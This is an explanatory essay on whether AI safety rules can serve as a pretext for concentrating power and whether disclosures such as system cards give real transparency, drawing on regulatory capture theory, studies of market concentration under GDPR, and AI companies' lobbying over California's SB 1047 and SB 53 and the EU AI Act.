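# AI Safety as a Cover for Concentrating Power, and Transparency That Obscures

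## What would make a safety measure a cover, and a disclosure opaque?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, accidents or behaviour that a system's makers did not intend. Its measures include tests before a model's release, licences for developers, limits on who may use a model, and published reports on risk. People disagree about whether these measures work and whom they serve. Critics say that safety measures can concentrate power in a few companies or governments, sometimes by design, and that transparency measures, which should let outsiders check on those companies and governments, can leave the public knowing less. Defenders reply that the dangers are real, and that almost any rule strong enough to reduce them will burden some companies more than others.

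Much of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California law sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. Some developers release a model with open weights, meaning they publish its trained parameters and let others run and modify it. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it typically publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added.

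A safety measure is a cover if its stated purpose hides the purpose that drives it. People often accuse a measure of being a cover on evidence that supports only a weaker charge.

### Side effect, welcome effect, pretext

A hypothetical law requires a licence for anyone who trains a model above some threshold of computing power. To get the licence, a developer must pay an outside laboratory to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, then wait six months for the results. Models already on sale need no licence. The tests cost $20 million per model, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a third of the funding of a start-up that has raised $60 million. Three large companies lobby for the law, and two years later they own every licensed model.

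A critic who says that the rule concentrated power is making a claim about its consequences, not about anyone's state of mind. The claim could be true even if none of the three companies foresaw the concentration. Relevant evidence includes market shares, prices and the number of new entrants, preferably compared with figures from a country without such a rule, since the start-ups might have failed anyway.

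A critic might also claim that the companies foresaw the effect and welcomed it. Market shares can't establish this, but internal forecasts, memos to investors, or records of what lobbyists requested in private could. Even then, a company can welcome an advantage and still believe the danger is real, just as a surgeon can be glad of the fee for an operation the patient needs.

Calling the rule a pretext makes the further claim that the companies supported it because they wanted fewer rivals, not because they were concerned about weapons. Good evidence would be a memo in which a company's own scientists call the tests useless, or a company's campaign against a cheaper test that catches the same models. The charge also has to specify whose pretext it was, because supporters of the same rule can have different motives. A legislator may have voted for it out of fear of an attack, while the company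 that drafted it wanted only to slow down a competitor.

Proving that a rule is a pretext doesn't settle whether the danger exists. If the models do help people make weapons, the rule may save lives whatever its sponsors' motives were. Sponsors can also sincerely fear a danger that turns out to be imaginary. The rule is then a mistake rather than a cover, though it may still shut out the start-up.

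Tobacco regulation addresses a grave danger, but it may also benefit a company that supports it. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied aggressively for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of a scholarly book on the subject, Philip Wallach says it is easy to tell a story in which the company mainly wanted to make life hard for upstart competitors. He doesn't prove this or produce internal documents, but even if that was the motive, cigarettes are just as deadly.

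### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this kind of alliance its standard name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, where he found that people in the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some were afraid he would get the rules removed. His explanation starts with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

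Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) described what each party contributes. The Baptists give politicians a moral case to make in public, and they monitor enforcement at no cost to the bootleggers. The bootleggers quietly put up money. In his view a lasting rule needs both. The two groups differ over details, though. A bootlegger would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because he wants fewer sellers but just as many drinkers. So Yandle looks for clues to the bootleggers' influence in a rule's fine print, such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or grandfather clauses, which exempt what already exists. The invented licensing rule has a grandfather clause. This is only a clue, since a legislature might exempt existing models simply because recalling them would disrupt thousands of customers.

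His best example is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its profit for one quarter rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. The company also employed biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. The searches suggest that Weyerhaeuser helped bring about its gains and wasn't just lucky, but they have no bearing on whether the owls needed the trees.

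In the AI case, the Baptist might be a researcher who fears an engineered pandemic, and the bootlegger a company that would like fewer rivals. One person can also play both roles. An employee of a frontier developer may be frightened of the technology and hold shares in the firm, and may not know which consideration weighs more. The bootlegger also doesn't have to be an AI company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralised government regulator, holds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects pressure from lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, which all have something to lose from AI and could try to sway a regulator.

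### Regulatory capture, and how hard it is to prove

One weakness of the theory is that nearly every rule makes somebody richer. Yandle half concedes this when he remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once one knows the idea. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that Wallach reviewed, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) object to inferring a rule's purpose from its effects, a habit they trace to the economist George Stigler. They cite a reply by the economist Roger Noll that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

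Their own definition is stricter. Regulatory capture, for Carpenter and Moss, is the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, an investigator must

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and
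- show that the industry meant to bring this about and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss argue that showing an industry benefits from a rule is "deeply insufficient" on its own, because coincidence, mistakes, bureaucratic drift or a good rule with a profitable by-product could produce the same result. In the terms used above, they do not infer a welcome effect, let alone a pretext, from a side effect.

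The standard is very high, and they admit that it may miss real cases. They defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are currently far more common. Wallach points out that it is disputed whether even their best example, the agency that once regulated American airlines, meets the standard. Requiring intent also excludes what James Kwak, a contributor to the book, calls cultural capture, in which officials come to identify with the people they regulate, or defer to them because of their status, without anyone necessarily having planned it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise says that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

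A looser standard may be justified when designing a rule rather than accusing someone. A legislator worried about the fee's side effect can reasonably lower it for start-ups without proving anyone's motives. The strict standard seems right when a company is accused of using safety as a cover. Wallach observes that a charge of capture lets the accuser avoid showing why a policy is bad, since anyone who defends it can be dismissed as a tool of the industry. A charge of pretext can be used in the same way.

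Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with an entirely new one. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rule worse than it could be, but the rule still does more good than harm. The distinction depends on the rule's net effect on the public, so a regulation written wholly to please an industry can still count as weakly captured. Later in the book, they suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. If that suspicion is correct, proof that a safety rule began as a pretext is a reason to rewrite it, but only sometimes a reason to repeal it.

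### Market, state and command

Capture theory developed from the study of industries and their regulators, where the power at stake was mostly the ability to charge high prices. The dispute over AI involves more than pricing power.

The licensing rule concentrates power in the market when three companies face no new rivals and can set their terms to customers. It concentrates power in the state if the licensing office can refuse a company that has annoyed the government, or can demand to inspect a company's models before approving it. Such state power would hurt the three companies, so a rule can concentrate power while harming the incumbents whom critics suspect of wanting it.

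Power can also take the form of command over AI systems, meaning the ability to decide what they do, what they refuse and whose instructions they follow. Command and market share can move in opposite directions. A company that judges its best model too dangerous to sell gives up revenue, but its staff remain the only people who can use the model. If a government took over that company, it would end the company's market power and gain command of its AI systems. Publishing the model's weights would spread command to anyone with the hardware to run it, including people who want a weapon. The accusation that a measure "concentrates power" is therefore incomplete unless the critic says which kind of power and who would hold it.

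### Disclosure, transparency and accountability

The complaint about transparency also conflates disclosure with transparency. Disclosure means releasing information, whether or not anyone can use it. Transparency means outsiders can find, understand and act on the information that matters. A 200-page system card is a disclosure, but its transparency depends on whether, say, an independent biologist can find the weapons tests in it and judge how good they were.

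Accountability requires an audience that can act on what it is told. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021), adopts political scientist Mark Bovens's model, in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum that can deliberate on it and impose consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the public, and each needs different information. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (2023), Stefan Larsson, Kashyap Haresamudram and colleagues likewise ask to whom an algorithm should be transparent, because a regulator's staff and a patient cannot use the same document.

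So a company can disclose a great deal without being held accountable. Ville Aula and Tero Erkkilä (2024) explain in *AI and transparency* that most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge what they read, and that knowing about a harm may achieve little if no existing law covers it. They add that selective transparency can give users a false sense of security. They also find that people want transparency both for accountability, which aims to control the use of AI, and for trust, which aims to get the public to accept it, and that these purposes conflict. A reassuring document can build trust without giving courts or regulators information they could use to hold the company accountable.

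In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in models, and Cobbe and colleagues extend them to the organisations around those models.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. Cobbe and colleagues cite the case of an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. A duty to disclose can deal with such secrecy, though Larsson and colleagues note that the law also protects some secrets for the sake of security or competition.

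Another source of opacity is a lack of technical literacy, which leaves most people unable to understand what is disclosed. Education and expert intermediaries help. Larsson and colleagues worry that calls for more "AI literacy" can shift the job of scrutiny to individual users, who have the least power to act on what they learn.

The last source of opacity is machine learning itself. A model produces its outputs through mathematical operations whose scale and form do not match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. For example, anyone can download every parameter of an open-weight model and still not understand its reasoning.

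As with the concentration of power, intent is a separate question. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting" opacity, in which the people who build a system never think to record the decisions that an investigator would later need. Strategic opacity, in which an organisation releases information in a form chosen to obscure it, can look the same from outside.

### When the same company holds the evidence

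The licensing rule is based on the finding that the models help people make weapons. That finding most likely comes from a frontier developer's tests of its own model. The company reports the result in its system card but withholds the details, for the good reason that they would help a weapon-maker. It then recommends a licence that requires tests much like the ones it already runs.

A legislator in this position cannot easily tell whether a warning is honest or merely convenient, because she would need the withheld results to judge how large the danger is and whether a cheaper test or a lighter rule would meet it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that this gap in information between industry and regulators makes capture more likely, as do rapid innovation and concentrated resources. It counts AI among the prime examples of all three. In a mathematical model by Nolan McCarty, another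 contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, firms that understand a complex subject better than their regulator can largely dictate the terms of regulation, and a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with them.

Wallach doubts two assumptions that drive this result, that a regulator could buy accurate knowledge if it spent enough and that firms fully understand the harm they may do. The doubt about firms applies especially to AI, because machine learning is opaque even to experts. A developer may be the only party with the test results and still not know what they mean, so it could overstate or understate the danger in good faith. It would still choose which results the legislator sees, and that choice would heavily influence which remedy looks reasonable to her.

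## How can safety rules keep competitors out?

A safety rule can keep competitors out because an established industry lobbied for a barrier, or because compliance costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. In the best-known account of such lobbying, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

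Stigler asks why the US oil industry, then protected by quotas on imported petroleum, didn't ask for cash instead. By his figures, the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. His explanation is that existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer who started refining to collect it. A barrier to entry avoids this by keeping newcomers out. He therefore predicts that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter.

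He gives several examples. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new trunk carriers since 1938. The federal deposit insurer had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences, but the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight was growing.

His study of truck weight limits deals with something closer to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which a legislator could defend as a way to protect the roads. The railways also had reason to want limits, because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Road damage can't explain that difference. The limits reflected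 both the public's interest in its roads and the railways' interest in weak competitors. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. For four-wheel trucks, these factors account for about half of the variation between states.

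Stigler's article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase. Later economists have narrowed his claim. One retrospective in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, says that he "overclaims" in his most famous line. Another ProMarket retrospective (2021) notes that industries oppose new regulation too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins. The theory better fits what happens after a rule exists.

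The economist Sam Peltzman accepts a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can weaken competition, whether or not anyone planned it. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their high administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit.

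### A cost that doesn't shrink with the firm

If complying with a rule costs every firm the same amount each year, it takes a larger share of revenue from smaller firms. A compliance programme costing $10 million a year takes 0.05% of annual revenue from a company with $20 billion and 20% from one with $50 million, a share 400 times as large. A levy of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both.

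Whether the small firm survives depends on its profit margin. Suppose both companies keep 10% of revenue as profit before compliance costs. The large one makes $2 billion, so the programme barely affects its profit. The small one makes $5 million, pays $10 million for compliance and ends the year with a $5 million loss. At that margin, a firm needs $100 million in revenue to break even.

Waiting costs money too. Under the hypothetical licensing law, a start-up that spends $4 million a month on salaries and computing would spend $24 million during the six-month wait, more than it pays for the test. An incumbent can earn revenue from its existing models while it waits.

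The usual reply is that a law can exempt small firms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for its heavier duties at $500 million in yearly revenue. With the same threshold, the burden of the $10 million programme changes as follows.

| Yearly revenue | Burden without a threshold | Burden with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2.0% | 0% |
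| $501 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold helps a lot. The start-up pays nothing, and no firm loses more than about 2% of its revenue. But a firm just above the threshold still loses 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. The threshold can also discourage growth. At a 10% margin, a firm with just under $500 million in revenue makes $50 million in profit. Once it crosses the threshold, its revenue has to reach $600 million before it makes that much again. The firm may stay small on purpose, or sell itself to a larger company that already runs a compliance programme. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

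Stigler observed that politics sometimes favors small firms, because they have more influence over a political decision than over a market price. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

Which firms a rule covers also depends on what its threshold measures. A start-up that has raised $2 billion but has no sales yet is below any revenue threshold, but it may well exceed a threshold set in computing operations. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold will cover more firms over time, including poorer ones, unless it is raised.

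Defenders of regulation also argue that computing costs already exclude almost everyone. If it takes $500 million to train a frontier model, a $10 million programme adds 2% to the cost of entry, and probably few firms could afford the first sum but not the second. This seems right for companies that want to build the largest models from scratch. It is much less persuasive for a firm that adapts someone else's model and is covered by the rule, because its other costs may be small. The argument also leaves out delay and any discretion the licensing office has to refuse an applicant.

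### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The closest case with measured effects is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies process personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. Firms had to audit and protect their data and answer users' requests. Violations could bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever was larger, so a small company could be fined many times its revenue.

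In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the technology vendors that help websites sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 sites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. The sites were drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world.

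One week after the law took effect, sites were using about 15% fewer vendors, and the cuts fell mostly on smaller ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is still very low, partly because they treated all vendors as one market. Among advertising vendors it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

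This differs somewhat from the fixed-cost mechanism. The rise in concentration didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so Johnson and colleagues attribute it to the websites' choices. They suggest that a site may favour a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems legally safer. If the second explanation is right, a small vendor could comply fully, at trivial cost, and still lose customers because they couldn't verify its compliance.

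By the end of 2018 the overall index was only 0.6% above its starting point, though advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The rebound is hard to interpret because the market was changing quickly anyway and there was no clean group of unaffected websites to compare with, so the study puts more weight on the first week. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The effect may have faded because small vendors adapted, or because websites stopped worrying.

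The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, keeps the 15% and 17% figures. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased (*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*).

The effects on mobile apps look much larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by 47.2%. They found new apps through Google's suggestions, so their data could be missing recent apps that Google hadn't suggested yet. They corrected for this by comparing groups of apps that had the same amount of time to appear in the data.

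The law seems to have kept out successful apps as well as junk. Many of the apps that left probably were junk, since developers already knew which of their products had few users. But the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same study. If developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, a rule that discourages half of new apps will also discourage nearly half of those that would have succeeded.

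Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who had stayed in business, so the true rates may be higher.

The evidence has a serious weakness, though, because the law covered any firm in the world that handled Europeans' data, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. Entry into Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause, but a slump across the app business would produce much the same pattern. Entry also began to fall before the law took effect. The study's explanation is that developers were planning ahead, but the decline may have been part of an existing trend. The study is a working paper that had not been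 peer reviewed.

Some of this doesn't carry over to AI. GDPR reduced revenue as well as raising costs, because advertising, which depended on personal data, brought in just over two thirds of app revenue. A duty to test a model for weapons knowledge doesn't affect how the developer makes money. GDPR also applied to millions of tiny products, whereas most proposals for frontier AI concern a handful of very rich companies. The 47% fall in entry is a meaningful figure because 200,000 apps arrive each quarter, but a similar percentage would mean almost nothing for AI if one or two developers arrive each year.

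The vendors' experience may apply better to AI. A hospital that buys an AI system will worry about its own liability, and might pick the largest supplier for the same reason that a website kept Google. A threshold wouldn't prevent this, because an exempt start-up would still have to convince the hospital's lawyers.

### When a weak rule falls on the smaller firm

Much AI regulation has to choose between targeting developers, which train general-purpose models, and specialists, which adapt those models for hospitals, law firms or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. In the game, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add, and the two share the revenue.

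In the simplest version of their model, customers pay more for safer products. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns the developer and the specialist $2 million each. A firm's own safety work costs the square of the units it adds, in millions of dollars, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product has two units of safety, and each firm makes $3 million.

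Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.6 units. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist must legally make up the difference. The finished product has 1.6 units, less than it had with no rule. The developer's profit rises to $3.2 million. The specialist has to do all the work, which costs $2.56 million, and its profit drops to $0.64 million.

Whether the rule backfires depends on how high the minimum is. With a minimum of 1.2 units, the developer would earn only $2.4 million by doing nothing, so it would carry on as before. A minimum somewhat above two units would raise safety. The harmful minimums lie in between, at or just below the level the market would have reached anyway. In the version published in July 2026, Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists for a broad class of games with this type of cost, although it can be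 narrow. A rule can also backfire when it binds both firms, but never when it binds only the developer.

In this example, the weak rule also moves money from the specialist to the developer. A specialist with $1 million in other fixed costs would survive in an unregulated market but fail under the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating specialists alone often leaves the developer better off, because the developer can squeeze their profits. So a developer that recommends light rules for "applications" and none for models may be making a modest-sounding proposal that benefits it at its customers' expense. It may also simply believe that harms depend on how people use a model.

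In a theoretical model of two firms, suitable requirements on both can raise safety and both firms' profits. Each firm would like to invest more if it could be sure that the other wouldn't cut back, and the law provides that assurance. Nobody has fitted the model to an actual law, and because only one of the firms is a developer, it can't show whether a rule reduces competition among developers.

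### Is AI unusually easy to capture?

The information gap between developers and regulators, discussed earlier, is one reason to expect industry to shape AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* adds an older argument about incentives. A rule that protects incumbents may be worth billions to a few companies and cost each member of the public a few dollars, so the companies have far more reason than the public to argue their case. Mistakes are hard to undo because changing an agency's rules has become so slow and risky that agencies avoid it. A law that requires today's tests could still require them when better ones exist, and companies that built their compliance programmes around the old tests would have little reason to seek a change.

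The article concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to existing general law, such as liability for harm. This would avoid creating a special barrier to entry. But liability works mainly after the damage is done, and no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The argument is therefore stronger for fraud or defamation by chatbots than for the dangers that motivate regulation of frontier AI.

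People who favour regulation share some of the concern. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, early advocates of rules for frontier models, warned in 2023 that licensing could centralise power. Yet experts on AI policy may worry more about the opposite outcome. In the 17 interviews behind *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main fear was capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals over others. That is hard to reconcile with Stigler's picture of an industry that welcomes rules because they keep competitors out, but it fits the complaint that industries usually fight new regulation. A weak rule that applied only to specialists would justify both fears.

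### Fewer competitors, slower race?

Some people concerned about AI risk think having fewer competitors could be a benefit. Two developers with equally good models might each be able to find a dangerous flaw by testing for another three months. But whoever releases first would win most of the customers, so both would be tempted to skip the tests. A single developer would lose only three months of sales by testing. If the flaw could kill a great many people, the delay might be worth higher prices.

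The argument depends on more than the number of firms. Two closely matched companies may race harder than ten with a clear leader, so removing eight weaker competitors would achieve little. A developer outside the law's reach would also keep racing. And competition can reward safety. In the game above, firms invest in safety because customers pay for it, but a monopolist has less reason to do so because its customers can't easily go elsewhere. Those customers would also all depend on one model and its undiscovered flaws.

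A law can also slow AI development without reducing the number of developers. If every developer must test for three months, none of them gains by skipping the tests, however many there are. In the invented licensing law, the six-month wait delays every new model, although it is harder on poor companies. The $20 million fee keeps out companies that can't pay it without slowing the rest. If the aim is caution, the state could cover the fee for small developers and keep the wait.

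## Have AI companies used safety arguments to shape or avoid regulation?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Critics saw this as a step towards regulatory capture, because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the market leader, was asking the state to decide who could compete with it.

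Some critics had interests of their own. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the interview study mentioned earlier, questions the sincerity of such charges when companies make them to their own advantage, and includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its examples.

Altman also asked the senators not to hold back smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research. With such an exemption, a start-up adapting someone else's model would not need a licence, but a rich newcomer training a model as capable as OpenAI's would. OpenAI has most reason to fear the second kind of competitor. The exemption makes the proposal less harmful to competition, but it is about as consistent with a selfish motive as with a sincere one.

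Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed that hearing and five later ones. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly said AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies should lead it, and that senators then took up these ideas. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause in development would happen. Leach writes that neither he nor Altman would consider regulation that slowed the technology, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's request for a licence the state could revoke.

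Her material does show how easily a witness can pair warnings of grave risks with a modest remedy. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Such rules fall mostly on specialists, an arrangement that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game.

OpenAI took a different position in Europe. Later in May 2023, Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. He withdrew the threat within days. The next month, TIME magazine published documents from 2022 in which OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk classification would have meant much stricter requirements.

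These positions are consistent. A person can believe that some future system will need a licence and that GPT-3, which mainly wrote passable prose, did not. But a rule that covers only future models doesn't restrict what a company sells now, so asking for one is weak evidence of sincerity. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. One of its interviewees also described industry efforts to weaken the AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its computing thresholds.

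### Two California bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, a bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that August, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California.

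OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though it had the money to comply. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that incumbents welcome costly safety rules because they keep competitors out, at least for a rule that carried legal liability. It also casts some doubt on OpenAI's call for licensing the year before, because Congress had passed no comparable law, and a company that wanted federal rules but not Californian ones would be subject to neither for the time being.

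The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, also opposed SB 1047 and asked for exceptions for open-source models. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, first asked for changes. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

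SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a separate and lighter law. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not include a general requirement to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it.

The split now extends to elections. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, with tens of millions of dollars in pledges to promote "industry-friendly policies". Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour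 AI safeguards. Critics who say that "the AI industry" uses safety as a cover therefore need to specify which companies they mean, because some of the industry's largest political spenders want fewer safety rules.

### What insiders and reporters noticed

Public positions are only part of the record, since much lobbying happens out of sight. The 17 interviews in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* took place in January and February 2024, mostly with people from American government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. The most common answers were

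- agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss (15 interviews),
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13),
- influence over academic research (10),
- information management, meaning the withholding or selective release of facts (9), and
- the social or technical status of people in the industry, and influence over the media (7 each).

These figures measure in how many interviews a channel came up as important, not how much any channel changed policy. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

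They did bring up safety when discussing agenda-setting. Some worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would fix the terms of later laws. One such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want a law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This resembles the classic use of safety as a barrier to entry. SB 53 shows how it could work, since the law requires the kind of framework that the largest developers had already published. That doesn't prove that the developers designed the law that way, because a legislator might also start from existing practice to write rules that companies can follow.

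In most of the other examples of agenda-setting, companies argued against safety rules. They told officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, that safety comes at the expense of innovation, or that open-source software drives economic growth. Some executives also used their technical status to play down danger, claiming, by one interviewee's account, that the people who build AI understand it and so aren't afraid of it.

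Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to hurt competitors, and two of them dismissed the idea. One said that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep newcomers out. The other said that AI companies had yet to sell their products successfully and so had no market to protect. This second argument was reasonable in early 2024, but the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year.

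Birhane and colleagues looked for evidence of capture in news articles instead. They coded 100 articles and found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms", which range from lobbying to breaking the law. Reuters published 75 of the articles around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture.

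In 49 of the articles, someone also offered a justification for what the company or government was doing. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Birhane and colleagues list 11 recurring justifications, and none is that AI is so dangerous that the state must restrict who builds it. The closest, which was uncommon, is that rules are necessary but companies' voluntary pledges are enough.

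News articles more often quote AI companies making the ordinary complaints of an industry that wants fewer rules than using fear to obtain strict ones. This counts against the view that safety talk is the industry's main tool, because reporters had plenty of chances to quote companies using it that way. For example, the British government called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk attended.

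The coding scheme weakens that conclusion somewhat. It includes "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing much about it, but most of the 27 mechanisms are ways to influence officials, soften rules or escape them. A coder could easily have missed a company publicly asking for a stricter law to hurt its competitors. The scheme also counts breaches of copyright or privacy law, although a company that breaks a rule hasn't necessarily bent it towards its own interests in the way Carpenter and Moss require.

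The totals also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

| Found in the article | 25 chosen articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Appeals to competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

The collection would have produced many more than 249 instances if it had included more of the chosen articles, and fewer if it had drawn only from Reuters. Coding the articles also took some judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

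A sample of press articles can't show what a company asked for in private, why it asked, or whether its argument changed a law, and Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim. A self-serving complaint can still be true. The number of new apps fell around the time of Europe's privacy law, which suggests that a company that warns of lost innovation may be right.

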